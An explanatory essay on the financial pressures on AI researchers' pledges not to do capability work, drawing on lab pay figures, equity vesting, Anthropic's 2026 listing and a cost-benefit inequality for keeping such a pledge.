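# How pay, equity, compute and replaceability strain AI researchers' pledges not to do capability work

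## What a restraint pledge asks of an AI researcher

A restraint pledge is a researcher's own promise not to do some kind of work, which in artificial intelligence is usually work that makes the most advanced systems more capable. People who make or urge such promises generally believe that AI systems are improving faster than anyone is learning to control them, and that the fairly small group of people able to build them could slow that improvement by declining to take part. Keeping the promise may mean turning down very high pay, giving up company shares and losing the use of computers that few other employers can afford. It may also achieve less than the pledger hopes if someone else does the work instead.

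Much of that work happens at frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general AI systems. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind clearly qualify, but it is less clear which other companies do. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a proposal for a researchers' pledge posted online in May 2026, also counts Meta AI, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek, though its author doubts whether researchers in China could safely join. A pledge that names companies lets signers do the same work at an unlisted company, so it is safer to define the pledge by the work.

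Capability work is research or engineering whose main effect is to make AI systems more capable rather than safer. A researcher defects by taking or continuing such work after promising not to.

### Where capability work ends

Some work is easy to classify. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 helped tune the cluster of graphics chips it runs on, and one of the changes raised its output speed by more than 20%, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). An engineer on that project is making a system faster and cheaper to run, which few people would call safety work.

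Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is much harder to classify as safety or capability work. Human raters compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and the first model is then trained to earn high predicted ratings. Researchers concerned with safety helped develop the method to get systems to do what people want. It also turned programs that only continued text into assistants that people would pay for, and critics think it sped up the race between labs more than it improved safety. Defenders can reply that a model that ignores its users' wishes is not safe.

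A second, newer example is from April 2026, when Anthropic disclosed, as SiliconANGLE also reported, that it had built an agent from its Claude model to study weak-to-strong supervision. In these techniques, a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model, and Anthropic's researchers hope to use them to oversee systems more capable than the people in charge of them. This is safety research, but an agent that can plan and run experiments on supervision can probably run experiments on other things too, and many safety researchers fear automated AI research more than any other development.

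In both cases the researcher's purpose is safety, and the gain in capability comes later, when other people use the result. The phrase "main effect" leaves it unclear whether that later gain counts. The wording matters a good deal to the signer's finances. A pledge that permits RLHF lets the signer take a job at a frontier lab on a frontier lab's pay, while one that excludes RLHF and similar work rules out many of the lab's better-paid research jobs. But the looser wording also makes it easier for a signer to drift into capability work labelled as safety without noticing that they have broken the pledge.

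### Three kinds of signed text

AI researchers sign many public statements, which vary greatly in what signers must do afterwards. Some are requests to governments or employers. Others are, at least in principle, promises to abstain from certain work, which may bind immediately or only once enough other people have made the same promise.

The largest recent example is *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement that employees of several frontier labs published on 28 July 2026. It asks the US government to back international work on the technical methods and rules that would let the world "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The signers argue that the leading companies may be close to automating AI research, that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the results, and that competition discourages companies and countries from slowing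 down alone. Allwork.Space reported that two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, supported the initiative.

The statement had 1,134 signers on its first day. The count passed 1,200 a day later (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*), and the software developer Simon Willison quoted a figure of 1,324 soon afterwards. The best breakdown comes from an unofficial copy of the launch-day list (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*), on which 867 people gave their names and 267 stayed anonymous. Of all the signers on that list, 533 were from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed, and so did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The list also includes recruiters and sales staff, who do no capability work and would give up little by pledging not to do it.

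None of the signers promised to stop any work. They include members of OpenAI's pretraining team, who work on the first and largest stage of building a model and could continue that work without contradicting the statement. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, stressed that the text "is not a call to stop" and noted that Anthropic and OpenAI had both officially endorsed it. Most signers were therefore agreeing with their employer. OpenAI's endorsement, which thezvi reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, even said the company believes the world may at some point need to pace AI development. Some of the 267 may still have feared consequences or just preferred privacy, but the list doesn't include their reasons.

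The signatures also don't show how many signers would go further. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that the many signers he had talked to "don't want a pause". But Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote beside his signature that people must coordinate to slow the race if they are to survive, and that no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed for a more modest reason, which was to help establish common knowledge that coordination might be necessary. A signature that demands little of the signer can serve that purpose, but it gives little evidence of what the same person would do if restraint meant losing their job.

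A request can be bold without binding the people who sign it. In October 2025, hundreds of scientists, politicians and others urged the suspension of work on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at many tasks (SiliconANGLE, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio sign statement urging suspension of AGI development*, 2025). In February 2026, staff at Google and OpenAI called on their own leaders to resist the Pentagon's demands over military uses of AI. Signing that letter probably took more nerve because it put pressure on the signers' employers, although people could sign anonymously (Axios, *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits*, 2026). The signers asked their companies to refuse the demands but did not promise to refuse such work themselves.

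An unconditional pledge commits the signer not to do capability work from that day on, whatever anyone else does. By early December 2026, no collective pledge of this kind by frontier-lab researchers had come to light, although a private or little-noticed one may exist. The nearest parallel may be the moratorium on mirror life, hypothetical organisms whose molecules are mirror images of the natural ones. The May 2026 proposal cites it as a case in which synthetic biologists voluntarily halted a line of work they had pioneered.

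Several events since July resemble a restraint pledge but don't bind individual researchers as a pledge would. On 12 September the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace of development (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*), and on 29 September six companies signed a White House accord of voluntary safety commitments (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). Those are company positions, so an employee who ignores them has broken no promise. Jacob Coxon, whose name is on the launch-day list, resigned from Anthropic in September with a public warning (Fortune, 2026). Resigning is a large sacrifice, but someone who resigns without making a pledge can join another lab the following year without breaking his word. In November Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, found insiders who thought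 that the companies should stop training new models entirely, but a researcher can hold that view about company policy and continue to train models.

A conditional pledge takes effect only once a stated number of other people have made it. Under the May 2026 proposal, signers would stop capability work for some months if enough employees at every frontier lab had signed, and their names would stay confidential until then. Signers would therefore give up little until the threshold was met, but a lot afterward. The proposal left both the threshold and the number of months open, and its author was not in a position to run the scheme.

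### The same promise from a student, a professor and an employee

How much a person gives up by keeping a pledge depends heavily on their outside option, the best alternative to their current job. The same promise to do no capability work can therefore require different sacrifices from a lab employee, a professor and a student.

The employee already holds a job that the pledge forbids. If the lab will move her to a safety team, she may lose almost nothing by keeping the pledge. If it won't, she has to leave for her next-best option, perhaps a post at a university or a nonprofit, and she may lose shares that she has been promised but does not yet own. According to the May 2026 proposal, some employees also lack the savings to go without pay, and a foreign researcher on an H-1B visa who loses the job has 60 days to find a new sponsor.

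The professor is in the opposite position. The pledge allows his current job but rules out his outside option, a job at a lab. He takes no pay cut when he signs, but he has to decline lab offers, and he faces that loss again whenever a recruiter writes. He may also lose some bargaining power with his university, which has less reason to match an offer it knows he cannot accept.

The student has neither job yet, so she loses the least of the three when she signs, but her eventual loss is the hardest to estimate. She is giving up future offers throughout her career while she knows little about her prospects or what she will later want the money for.

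Bidding for the most sought-after researchers has pushed some pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Facing Pressure From Within* (2026). These researchers also have unusual influence over their companies' policies, so those whose refusal would matter most would probably also lose the most money by refusing.

### The keeping condition

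It helps to put these considerations in one line. The inequality below is a bookkeeping device for comparing a pledger's reasons to keep a promise with the cost of keeping it. Nobody has estimated it for AI researchers. A pledger keeps the promise when

(1 − r)H + P + B ≥ Y + E + C

The signer does all the valuing, and every term covers the same period, say one year.

- H is the harm that the signer believes her capability work would do, expressed as the most she would give up to prevent it.
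- r is replaceability, the share of her contribution that would happen anyway if she withdrew.
- P is the cost to her of breaking her word, in guilt and in the opinion of people she respects.
- B is backing, meaning money, jobs, computing power or legal protection that an employer, a funder or a state gives to people who keep the pledge.
- Y is the pay gap, the yearly difference in total pay between the best job that the pledge forbids and the best job that it allows.
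- E is the equity she forfeits, meaning shares already promised to her that she loses by leaving (Y must then leave these out, or they count twice).
- C is the value to her of the computing power that she loses.

In an invented example, a professor would give up $1,000,000 to prevent the harm of a year's capability work, but he thinks 80% of his contribution would happen without him. Refusing is then worth $200,000 to him. He also values keeping his word at $100,000 and has $50,000 of backing, so his reasons to keep the pledge total $350,000. His reasons to break it total $300,000, because the pay gap is $250,000, he values the lost computing power at $50,000, and he has no shares to forfeit. He therefore keeps the pledge. If a lab then raises its offer by $100,000, the reasons to break it total $400,000 and he defects. Another $50,000 of backing would be just enough to hold him, as would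 lowering his estimate of replaceability from 80% to 75%.

That last figure shows how much can depend on r, which is also the term people find easiest to dispute. One reader of *Do you work at an AI lab?*, an online appeal to lab staff to quit, objected that the likely replacement would be almost as good at capability work and care far less about the danger. On that view, (1 − r)H is close to zero or even negative, leaving only P and B as reasons to keep the promise.

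The inequality fits some researchers poorly. One who thinks capability work is simply wrong may refuse to weigh her pledge against offers at all, which amounts to making P too large for any offer to outweigh. For everyone else, the terms can change after signing. The right side can grow if labs raise their offers, the gap in computing power between labs and universities widens, or shares rise. Fortune reported that Anthropic filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June 2026, and Mills noted that it had gone public by late November. An employee who signed a pledge that spring would have weighed her unvested shares at a private company's valuation, but by winter they would have had a market price.

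## How much pay a pledger gives up

For most people able to do capability work, the best job that a restraint pledge forbids is one at a frontier lab, so the pay gap depends mainly on what the labs pay. Labs rarely disclose what individual researchers earn, so outsiders have to work from company accounts, visa filings and press reports of particular offers. The accounts give averages, which a few very large packages can pull upward. Visa filings leave out shares, and the press mostly covers unusually large offers.

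### Average pay at the labs

OpenAI's stock compensation averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025. The Wall Street Journal got this figure from financial data that OpenAI had shown investors, in which the 2025 numbers were projections. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's stock compensation averages $1.5 million per employee*, stock compensation came to 46.2% of revenue, compared with about 6% at 18 other technology companies in the year before each went public. *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026) gave the company's 2025 revenue as $13 billion, and 46.2% of that is about $6 billion, or $1.5 million for each of roughly 4,000 employees.

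OpenAI pays salaries on top of stock, and for many roles they start above $200,000, Fore (2026) reported in *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average*. An employee with average stock and a $200,000 salary would therefore have had a package of about $1.7 million, mostly in shares of a private company, which are harder to spend than cash.

More recently, Kabir (2026), in *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*, used the company's updated prospectus to put average compensation in the third quarter of 2026 at $106,920 per employee a month, or nearly $1.3 million a year. That matches $1.7 billion divided among the roughly 5,300 people Anthropic employed at the end of September. The company was growing quickly, so it probably had fewer staff earlier in the quarter, which would make the true average somewhat higher.

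The average was even higher at OpenAI's British subsidiary, which spent £258 million on about 110 employees in 2025, or £2.3 million each, according to Ingham's *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025* (2026). About £794,000 of that was salary and most of the rest was shares. With so few employees, a few very senior people could account for much of the difference from the company-wide figure.

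None of these averages is specific to researchers. They include sales staff and recruiters, who probably earn less than researchers, and a few stars who earn far more. If 99 people in a company of 100 earn $1 million and the last earns $50 million, the average is $1.49 million, though nobody earns close to that. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) gives an even larger number, $43.9 million per Anthropic worker, but this is the gross value of all outstanding stock awards at the listing price, not a year's pay.

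### What an ordinary researcher earns

A median would be more useful, since it is the pay of the person in the middle. The nearest available figure comes from the filings US employers must make when they sponsor foreign workers. Ellis, an immigration service that compiles these filings, gives a median base salary of $280,000 for Anthropic's H-1B positions, which covers only sponsored staff. H1B Salary Data's *Research Engineer at Anthropic, PBC $215,000* shows a December 2025 filing for a research engineer at $215,000, the bottom of a range that runs up to $500,000.

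The highest base salaries have risen fast. In July 2025 the top figures in the filings were $530,000 for technical staff at OpenAI and $690,000 for research engineers at Anthropic, according to Nguyen's *What top US tech firms pay their employees* (2025). Less than a year later, two members of Anthropic's technical staff had base salaries of $1.12 million and $1.38 million, according to Business Insider reporting relayed in Shopifreaks' *Anthropic is quietly minting millionaires* (2026). Their job title is so general that they could be either researchers or executives.

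*The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, gives rough estimates of total yearly pay. Postdocs earn around $50,000, most frontier-lab researchers about $1 million, and superstars over $30 million. The frontier-lab figure is based on pay that mid-level OpenAI staff reported to the website Levels.fyi. The superstar figure is the least certain because it comes from news reports.

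Pay at safety nonprofits and government AI institutes is less well documented. Neither can give staff shares, and government institutes usually have to follow public-sector pay scales, so a million dollars a year is very unlikely at either. The example below assumes a nonprofit salary of $200,000, which is a guess at what an experienced technical researcher might earn.

### Meta's offers in 2025

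In July 2025 Meta began recruiting for a new group, Meta Superintelligence Labs, and offered some researchers as much as $300 million over four years. Much of this was cash or shares they could soon sell, and Meta also made up for equity that recruits lost by leaving their employers, according to *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*. Ruoming Pang, who oversaw AI models at Apple, left for a Meta package reportedly worth hundreds of millions of dollars, which Apple didn't try to match. OpenAI responded to the hiring spree with retention bonuses as high as $1.5 million.

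These offers went to very few people, but they matter to anyone signing a long-term pledge because they were hard to predict a decade earlier. DeepMind's staff cost about $345,000 each in 2014, and top compensation in the field had reached about $500,000 by 2017. A student who promised that year never to do capability work could reasonably have expected never to have to refuse more than $500,000 a year. Meta's largest packages later averaged $75 million a year, 150 times that amount.

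### Why labs pay so much for a few people

Epoch AI attributes these sums to what the economist Sherwin Rosen called the superstar effect, in which a small difference in ability produces a large difference in pay. This happens when one person's work can reach a very large market and several good people can't do the job of one excellent person. A plumber can fix only one sink at a time, so even the best can't earn hundreds of times the usual rate. But a researcher who improves the model behind ChatGPT can improve it for almost a billion users at once.

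Several good researchers can't replace an excellent one because labs are short of computing power. Epoch AI gives the example of a lab that can run only ten large experiments at a time. A very good researcher learns something useful from two of them, and a superstar, who has slightly better judgement about what to try, learns something from three. Hiring more very good researchers doesn't help much, because the lab can still run only ten experiments and would still learn something useful from only two.

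Suppose the ten experiments use $1 billion of computing power. With the very good researcher, the lab would have to run about five more experiments to get a third result, at a cost of another $500 million. The superstar gets that result from the original ten, so the lab could pay her almost $500 million more than her colleague and still save money. If the experiments cost twice as much, the most the lab could pay for her judgement would also double, even though her judgement was no better.

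A lab won't necessarily pay a researcher as much as it could afford to. If only one lab wanted her, it could hire her for slightly more than her next-best job paid. When several labs want her, each has a reason to outbid the others until her pay gets close to her value to them. Epoch AI thinks the race between labs pushes bids even higher, since a company that hopes to automate much of human labour may pay a great deal for a slightly better chance of doing so first.

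This account is probably incomplete. As Epoch AI acknowledges, top researchers also know the results of expensive experiments that rivals haven't run, and many of them manage teams. Nobody has a good measure of research quality, so labs may be overestimating how much it varies. The ten-experiment example also depends on every very good researcher finding the same two results. If their ideas differ, a lab could hire several of them and recover some of what the superstar would have found, which should reduce her premium.

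But if the account is even roughly right, the pay gap can widen after someone signs a pledge, even if her skills stay the same, just because the labs buy more chips and keep competing for the people who can use them well. Epoch AI expects the superstar effect to grow as more people use AI and researchers come to direct large numbers of AI agents.

### An offer two years after the pledge

Suppose a researcher at a safety nonprofit earns $200,000 a year and promises not to do capability work. No lab tries to hire her for two years, and then one makes her an offer. The table compares her nonprofit pay over the next five years with what she would earn at the lab, ignoring raises, tax and changes in share prices.

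| Offer | Lab pay per year | Pay gap per year | Gap over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary frontier-lab researcher | $1 million | $0.8 million | $4 million |
| Superstar | $30 million | $29.8 million | $149 million |
| Largest Meta packages of 2025 | $75 million | $74.8 million | $374 million |

The last row assumes a four-year package would continue at the same rate for a fifth year. If her pay instead fell to $1 million that year, the gap would be $300 million. In California, tax would take roughly half of the larger gaps. Shares could also end up worth much more or much less than on the day of the offer.

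Most pledgers should plan for the ordinary offer, which is large enough to change the result in the earlier example of the professor. If his pay gap were $800,000 instead of $250,000 and nothing else changed, he would have to value preventing the harm from a year of capability work at $3.5 million, rather than $1 million, to keep his pledge. For the largest Meta packages, he would have to value it at more than $370 million.

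### Andrew Tulloch and repeated offers

The best-known refusal of a very large offer lasted only a few months. In 2025 Meta reportedly offered Andrew Tulloch up to $1.5 billion over six years, and he turned it down. Tulloch had worked at Meta for 11 years before joining OpenAI in 2023 and then helping to found Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up led by OpenAI's former technology chief, Mira Murati. The $1.5 billion total assumed that all bonuses and stock would pay out in full, according to The Next Web's *Andrew Tulloch, Meta’s star AI recruit, is leaving*. A Meta spokesperson called the figure "inaccurate and ridiculous".

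Tulloch joined Meta anyway in October 2025. Thinking Machines said he had left for personal reasons, Reuters reported, and nobody has disclosed what pay he finally accepted. Less than a year later, he was leaving Meta. Albergotti (2026), in *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta*, wrote that he had delayed his departure until Meta launched its AI assistant, Muse. The Wall Street Journal said he was going to Anthropic, though neither company had confirmed it when The Next Web covered the story.

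Tulloch's case doesn't show whether he would have kept a restraint pledge, because he hadn't made one. He was choosing among OpenAI, Thinking Machines, Meta and Anthropic, which all build AI models, so a pledger would probably have had to avoid all four. It also isn't clear that money changed his mind, since the final sum is unknown and his circumstances may have changed in other ways.

Someone who refuses an offer may have to refuse it again, and a pledger keeps her word only if she turns down every offer. If she has a 90% chance of refusing each serious offer and gets two a year, her chance of refusing all ten over five years is about 35%. That figure is probably too low for a firmly committed person, because someone who has refused nine times is more likely than most to refuse a tenth. It may be too high for someone whose first refusal depended on colleagues who have since left.

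### The departures from Thinking Machines

Thinking Machines lost more people in January 2026, when three members of its founding team, Barret Zoph, Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz, returned to OpenAI. Reports of at least two more departures followed within days. The company had raised about $2 billion the previous July at a $12 billion valuation. Any safety nonprofit is likely to have far less money for salaries.

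The start-up still had trouble matching the larger labs' pay. Kahn and Goldman (2026), in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup*, explained that new labs can't afford many cash packages in the high six or seven figures. They can offer founding staff shares that might someday be worth billions. But a researcher may prefer shares in Google or Meta, which she can sell much sooner, or in a company closer to a stock market listing. A former OpenAI researcher in touch with the start-up's employees said the departures had more to do with money than anything else and that OpenAI was offering "insane packages".

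Money was only part of the reason for the exits. The same former researcher said they were frustrated with the company's product plans, and Kahn and Goldman thought that limited computing power might also have played a role. Murati told staff that she had dismissed Zoph for unethical conduct, a concern that OpenAI said it did not share. Their falling-out had begun months earlier over his relationship with a colleague, and he said he had approached OpenAI about returning as early as October 2025, according to Contrary Research's *Thinking Machines Lab*. So the exits are decent evidence that a well-funded start-up can be outbid, but they don't show how big a raise it took to move anyone.

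The winning bidder did not keep them for long either. CTech's *Meta loses its $1.5 billion AI recruit* reported that by September 2026 Zoph had moved to Google and Metz to Meta.

### People who stay for less

Some researchers turn down more money, at least for a while. Meta approached more than a dozen people at Thinking Machines in 2025, and as of August none had accepted, according to a Wired report cited in Gulf News' *Who is Andrew Tulloch*. Those who refused may have expected their own shares to become just as valuable, so their refusals don't prove they cared little about money. Some also joined Meta later. Besides Tulloch, Meta hired five of the start-up's founding members in the spring of 2026.

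Meta has retained staff less well than its spending might suggest. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports an analysis by the data company Zeki of 20,900 people in research and advanced-engineering roles at ten companies. In 2025 Anthropic hired 22 such people for every one who left, OpenAI hired 5.7 and Meta hired 3. Google DeepMind's ratio had fallen to about 2 by the third quarter of 2026. Demis Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive, had already rejected the idea that Google was losing its hold on talent, saying "we win our fair share" (Albergotti, 2026, *DeepMind Chief Demis Hassabis says Google’s still winning AI talent*).

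These ratios exaggerate the differences in loyalty, because a company that is growing quickly hires many people for each departure even if its staff leave at a normal rate. Zeki's growth figures allow a rough correction. Anthropic's research and engineering staff grew by about 152% a year, so if it hired 22 people for each one who left, departures were only about 7% of its staff at the start of the year. The same calculation gives about 21% for OpenAI and 27% for DeepMind. These percentages are rough, because the growth rates are averages since 2022 and the ratios cover shorter periods, but they suggest that Anthropic's advantage is real and a good deal smaller than 22 to 2.

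Short tenures and high pay, rather than devotion, could explain even Anthropic's advantage in keeping staff. The investor Paul Kedrosky estimated that half of Anthropic's employees had been there for less than about nine months, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026), so many of them have hardly had time to leave. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI engineers were eight times as likely to leave for Anthropic as the reverse. Visa filings from the summer of 2025 show that Anthropic's top base salaries were also higher than OpenAI's, so these moves don't necessarily show a preference for Anthropic's mission.

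Anthropic seems to worry about why people join. Fore (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* that the company asks job candidates what they would do if its stock fell to zero. Candidates can easily give a noble answer without meaning it, so the question probably screens out only those who answer carelessly.

Retention is also a limited measure of restraint, since most people who leave one frontier lab seem to go to another. Of those who left DeepMind in the year before Zeki's analysis, 60% went to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI. Current and former employees told Nolan that people left partly because of low morale, frustration over Google's position in the AI race, cash offers and the prospect of valuable shares elsewhere. Some older staff also disliked being asked to build products when they had joined to do research. These are all reasons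 to change employers, but only some would make a person want to stop doing capability work.

### The price at which someone would switch

The amount that would make a particular person switch jobs can be much higher or lower than the pay gap. Someone who chose a $200,000 nonprofit job over a $1 million lab job has shown that she values the other differences between the jobs at $800,000 a year or more. A colleague who took the same nonprofit job because no lab would hire her has the same salary and, on paper, the same pay gap, but she hasn't shown that preference. Researchers already at the labs are a poor guide to either of them, because people who care a lot about money are more likely to have joined one.

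Extra money also tends to matter less to people who already have more. A raise from $200,000 to $1 million could pay for a house in San Francisco, while adding $800,000 to $30 million would change very little. On this reasoning, the largest offers should be less tempting than their size suggests, at least to people who would spend the money on themselves.

Some people, however, would give the extra money away. Fore noted that all seven of Anthropic's cofounders have pledged to donate 80% of their wealth. A pledger with similar intentions might see an $800,000 pay gap as the salaries of four nonprofit safety researchers she could have funded. This gives her a moral argument for taking the lab job, and to reject it she would have to believe that a year of her own capability work does more harm than four safety researchers could make up for.

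## How unvested and vested shares change the cost of leaving

Labs pay much of these sums in shares that vest gradually. An employee who leaves to keep a restraint pledge may therefore forfeit unvested shares, and how many depends on the month she leaves.

### Options, stock units and vesting

Companies mainly award equity as stock options or stock units. A stock option lets an employee buy a share at a fixed price, usually the share's estimated value on the day of the grant. If her fixed price is $3 and the share later trades at $83, she gains $80. If the share falls below $3, she has no reason to use the option. A stock unit is a promise to give her a free share, so it has value as long as the share does.

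Vesting is the process by which promised shares become the employee's own, usually over four years at American technology companies. Many companies add a cliff, an initial period during which an employee who leaves keeps no shares. The cliff is usually a year, but AI labs have shortened it as they compete for staff. Anthropic's is six months, and The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that OpenAI was dropping its cliff.

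Vested shares can still be hard to sell. At a private company, staff can usually sell only when the company allows it, often through a tender offer, in which investors buy shares from employees at a set price. Some Anthropic employees sold some of their shares to investors before the company went public, according to *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever*. After a stock market listing there are plenty of buyers, but a lock-up usually stops staff and early investors from selling most of their shares for a period.

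Options can make leaving expensive even after they vest. Many companies give departing staff only about 90 days to use them. Someone with 100,000 options priced at $3 each would need $300,000 to buy the shares, and she might owe tax on a gain she can't yet turn into cash. Some companies allow several years, which removes most of this problem.

### A $4 million grant

Suppose a lab gives a new researcher $4 million in stock units that vest over four years. The first six months' worth vests all at once after six months, and the rest vests in equal monthly amounts. The table shows how much she would keep and forfeit, before tax, if she left at different times.

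| Month she leaves | Share price | Keeps | Forfeits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Unchanged | $0 | $4 million |
| 6 | Unchanged | $0.5 million | $3.5 million |
| 24 | Unchanged | $2 million | $2 million |
| 24 | Tripled | $6 million | $6 million |
| 36 | Tripled | $9 million | $3 million |

If she leaves in month 4, she forfeits the whole grant, including $500,000 that would have vested two months later. By month 24, half the grant has vested. The unvested half would be worth $2 million at the original price, but $6 million if the price has tripled. Leaving would then cost her 50% more than it did on her first day, even though only half the vesting period remains. If the price stays at that level, the amount she would forfeit doesn't fall back to $4 million until month 32.

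She would have to work two more years to get the $6 million, so losing it isn't quite like paying a fine. The keeping condition covers one year, so its equity term, E, should include only the shares that would have vested in the next 12 months. At month 24, those shares are worth $3 million if the price has tripled. At month 4, they are worth about $1.3 million at the original price, because by month 16 she would have received 16 months' worth of shares.

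A rise in the share price also makes her old grant better than most new ones. If another lab offered her a new $4 million grant at current prices, she would receive $1 million a year in stock, while her existing grant pays $3 million a year. This makes her harder for a rival to hire, and much harder for a safety nonprofit. Many companies also give staff further grants, so there may never be a time when she would give up little by leaving.

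When the share price falls, leaving costs her less. If the price dropped to a third of its original level, she would forfeit only about $670,000 by leaving at month 24.

### Anthropic's listing

Anthropic and its selling shareholders priced the company's shares at $83 for its IPO. The shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, opening at $111.50 and closing at $97.17 (Cameron, 2026, *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*). They closed at $88.30 the next day and fell below $83 for the first time on 24 November (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time*). An employee whose stock was worth $10 million at the offering price would have had $13.4 million at the opening and less than $10 million five days later.

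Estimates of the combined wealth of Anthropic's 5,300 or so employees range from $232 billion to $433 billion, mainly because they include different people and use different share prices. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth*, gave the lower figure, or about $44 million per worker. That is close to what Anthropic's filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) imply. According to Cameron, the filings show that employees held around 1.8 billion options at an average exercise price of $2.91, plus other awards worth more than 1.1 billion shares. At $83 a share, the gain on the options would be about $144 billion and the other awards would be worth at least $91 billion.

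The higher figure comes from the financier Steve Rattner, whose analysis appears in *There are now more centimillionaires at Anthropic than all of L.A* (Fore, 2026). Rattner used the $97.17 closing price and included the seven cofounders. Their stakes were worth nearly $20 billion each at $83, so they would account for about $163 billion of his total. That leaves $270 billion for everyone else, which matches Cameron's figure at the same price.

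The typical employee has far less than $44 million. Hill, a firm that invests in private companies, estimated that up to 2,800 employees had more than $10 million each at the offering price. That is just over half the staff, so the median is probably around $10 million. About 600 people, or 11%, had at least $100 million, though CNBC's count was lower, at 400 or more early hires. Nearly everyone seems to have reached $1 million, since Free Press Journal's *Anthropic IPO Turns Over 5,000 Employees Into Millionaires* (2026) put the number of employee millionaires at 5,100.

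Hill's numbers come from a model, because nobody outside the company knows what each person holds. It is also unclear how much of this stock has vested. A figure based on outstanding awards normally includes shares that staff would lose by leaving and omits shares they already own outright. So the typical employee might have $10 million on paper but keep much less after leaving. Recent hires are probably in the weakest position, because they joined when the shares were already expensive and most of their awards can't have vested yet.

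According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the listing also gave staff other than the founders Class E stock, which lets them vote on certain limited matters but gives them no economic rights. A company controlled by the cofounders has 50.1% of the vote on most matters that go to stockholders, although a separate trust generally chooses most of the board. An employee who hopes to slow the company down from within will therefore get little help from her shares, and her influence will depend mostly on her work and on whether managers listen to her.

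### When staff can sell

Fore reported that employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first day and another 35% after Anthropic publishes its results for 2026. More than half of their stock will stay locked up until later in 2027. Someone with $10 million of vested stock could have sold $1 million at the offering price in November, but would have to wait until the new year to sell the next $3.5 million, at the market price at that time.

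MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) used the prospectus to work out how many shares can be sold from each date. On the first day, directors and officers other than the founders, along with current and former employees and consultants, could sell up to 315 million shares. Four more blocks of 303 million to 353 million shares each become eligible for sale on 15 December, 5 January, 19 January and 2 February. Investors probably hold most of these, because the next release for employees comes after the annual results. A further 1.7 billion shares become eligible on the second full trading day after those results, and the rest follow in stages over the year.

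Unlike vesting, a lock-up gives an employee no direct reason to stay, although people often call both golden handcuffs. If she resigns, she normally keeps her vested shares and can sell them when the lock-up ends, like everyone else. Anthropic's former employees could also take part in the first day's sales. The lock-up only delays the money, which matters if she can't afford to live on a smaller salary until then.

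### How wealth changes the sacrifice

Anthropic's listing could make employees more likely to stay or more likely to leave. Their unvested shares are now worth a great deal, so they have more reason to stay until those shares vest. But they have also become much richer, so further pay should matter less to them. Palazzolo raised the second possibility on the day of the listing, in *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?*

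Economists often represent the second effect with logarithmic utility, the assumption that a person's satisfaction rises by the same amount each time her wealth doubles. The value of a gain is then

ln(wealth after the gain) − ln(wealth before it)

For someone with $0.5 million, a gain of $5 million multiplies her wealth by 11, and the natural logarithm of 11 is about 2.40. For someone with $40 million, the same gain multiplies her wealth by 1.125, whose logarithm is about 0.12. The $5 million therefore gives the first person about 20 times as much satisfaction. To give the second person as much, an employer would have to multiply her wealth by 11, which would take a gain of $400 million.

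The same formula changes the result for the researcher with the $4 million grant. Suppose she had $0.5 million in savings when she joined. At month 4, staying for the whole grant would multiply her wealth by nine, from $0.5 million to $4.5 million. At month 24, after the share price has tripled, she has $6.5 million, and staying would slightly less than double it, to $12.5 million. The cost of leaving has risen from $4 million to $6 million in dollars but has fallen by about 70% when measured by the formula.

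A higher share price can do little to reverse this. Halfway through the grant, her vested shares are worth as much as her unvested ones at any price, so staying can at most double her wealth. People who have vested very little have the strongest financial reason to stay, and at Anthropic that means the many recent hires. An early employee may have unvested stock worth far more and still find it much easier to give up.

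Wealth also changes how much a person would pay to avoid doing harm. A researcher with $0.5 million might give up $100,000, or 20% of her wealth, to prevent the damage she expects from her work. If she had $40 million, then with logarithmic utility and the same moral views she would still give up 20%, which is now $8 million. In the keeping condition, her H rises from $100,000 to $8 million, while the salary and shares on the other side stay at their dollar value. On these assumptions, a listing could make some employees willing to leave even if their views had not changed.

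These numbers depend on what counts as wealth. A researcher with $0.5 million in the bank who can expect to earn millions over her career is better off than her bank balance alone would indicate. Adding $5 million of expected future earnings to both people in the first example would cut the ratio from 20 to about six. The formula is also a poor fit for people who plan to give their money away, since they may value the last million as highly as the first.

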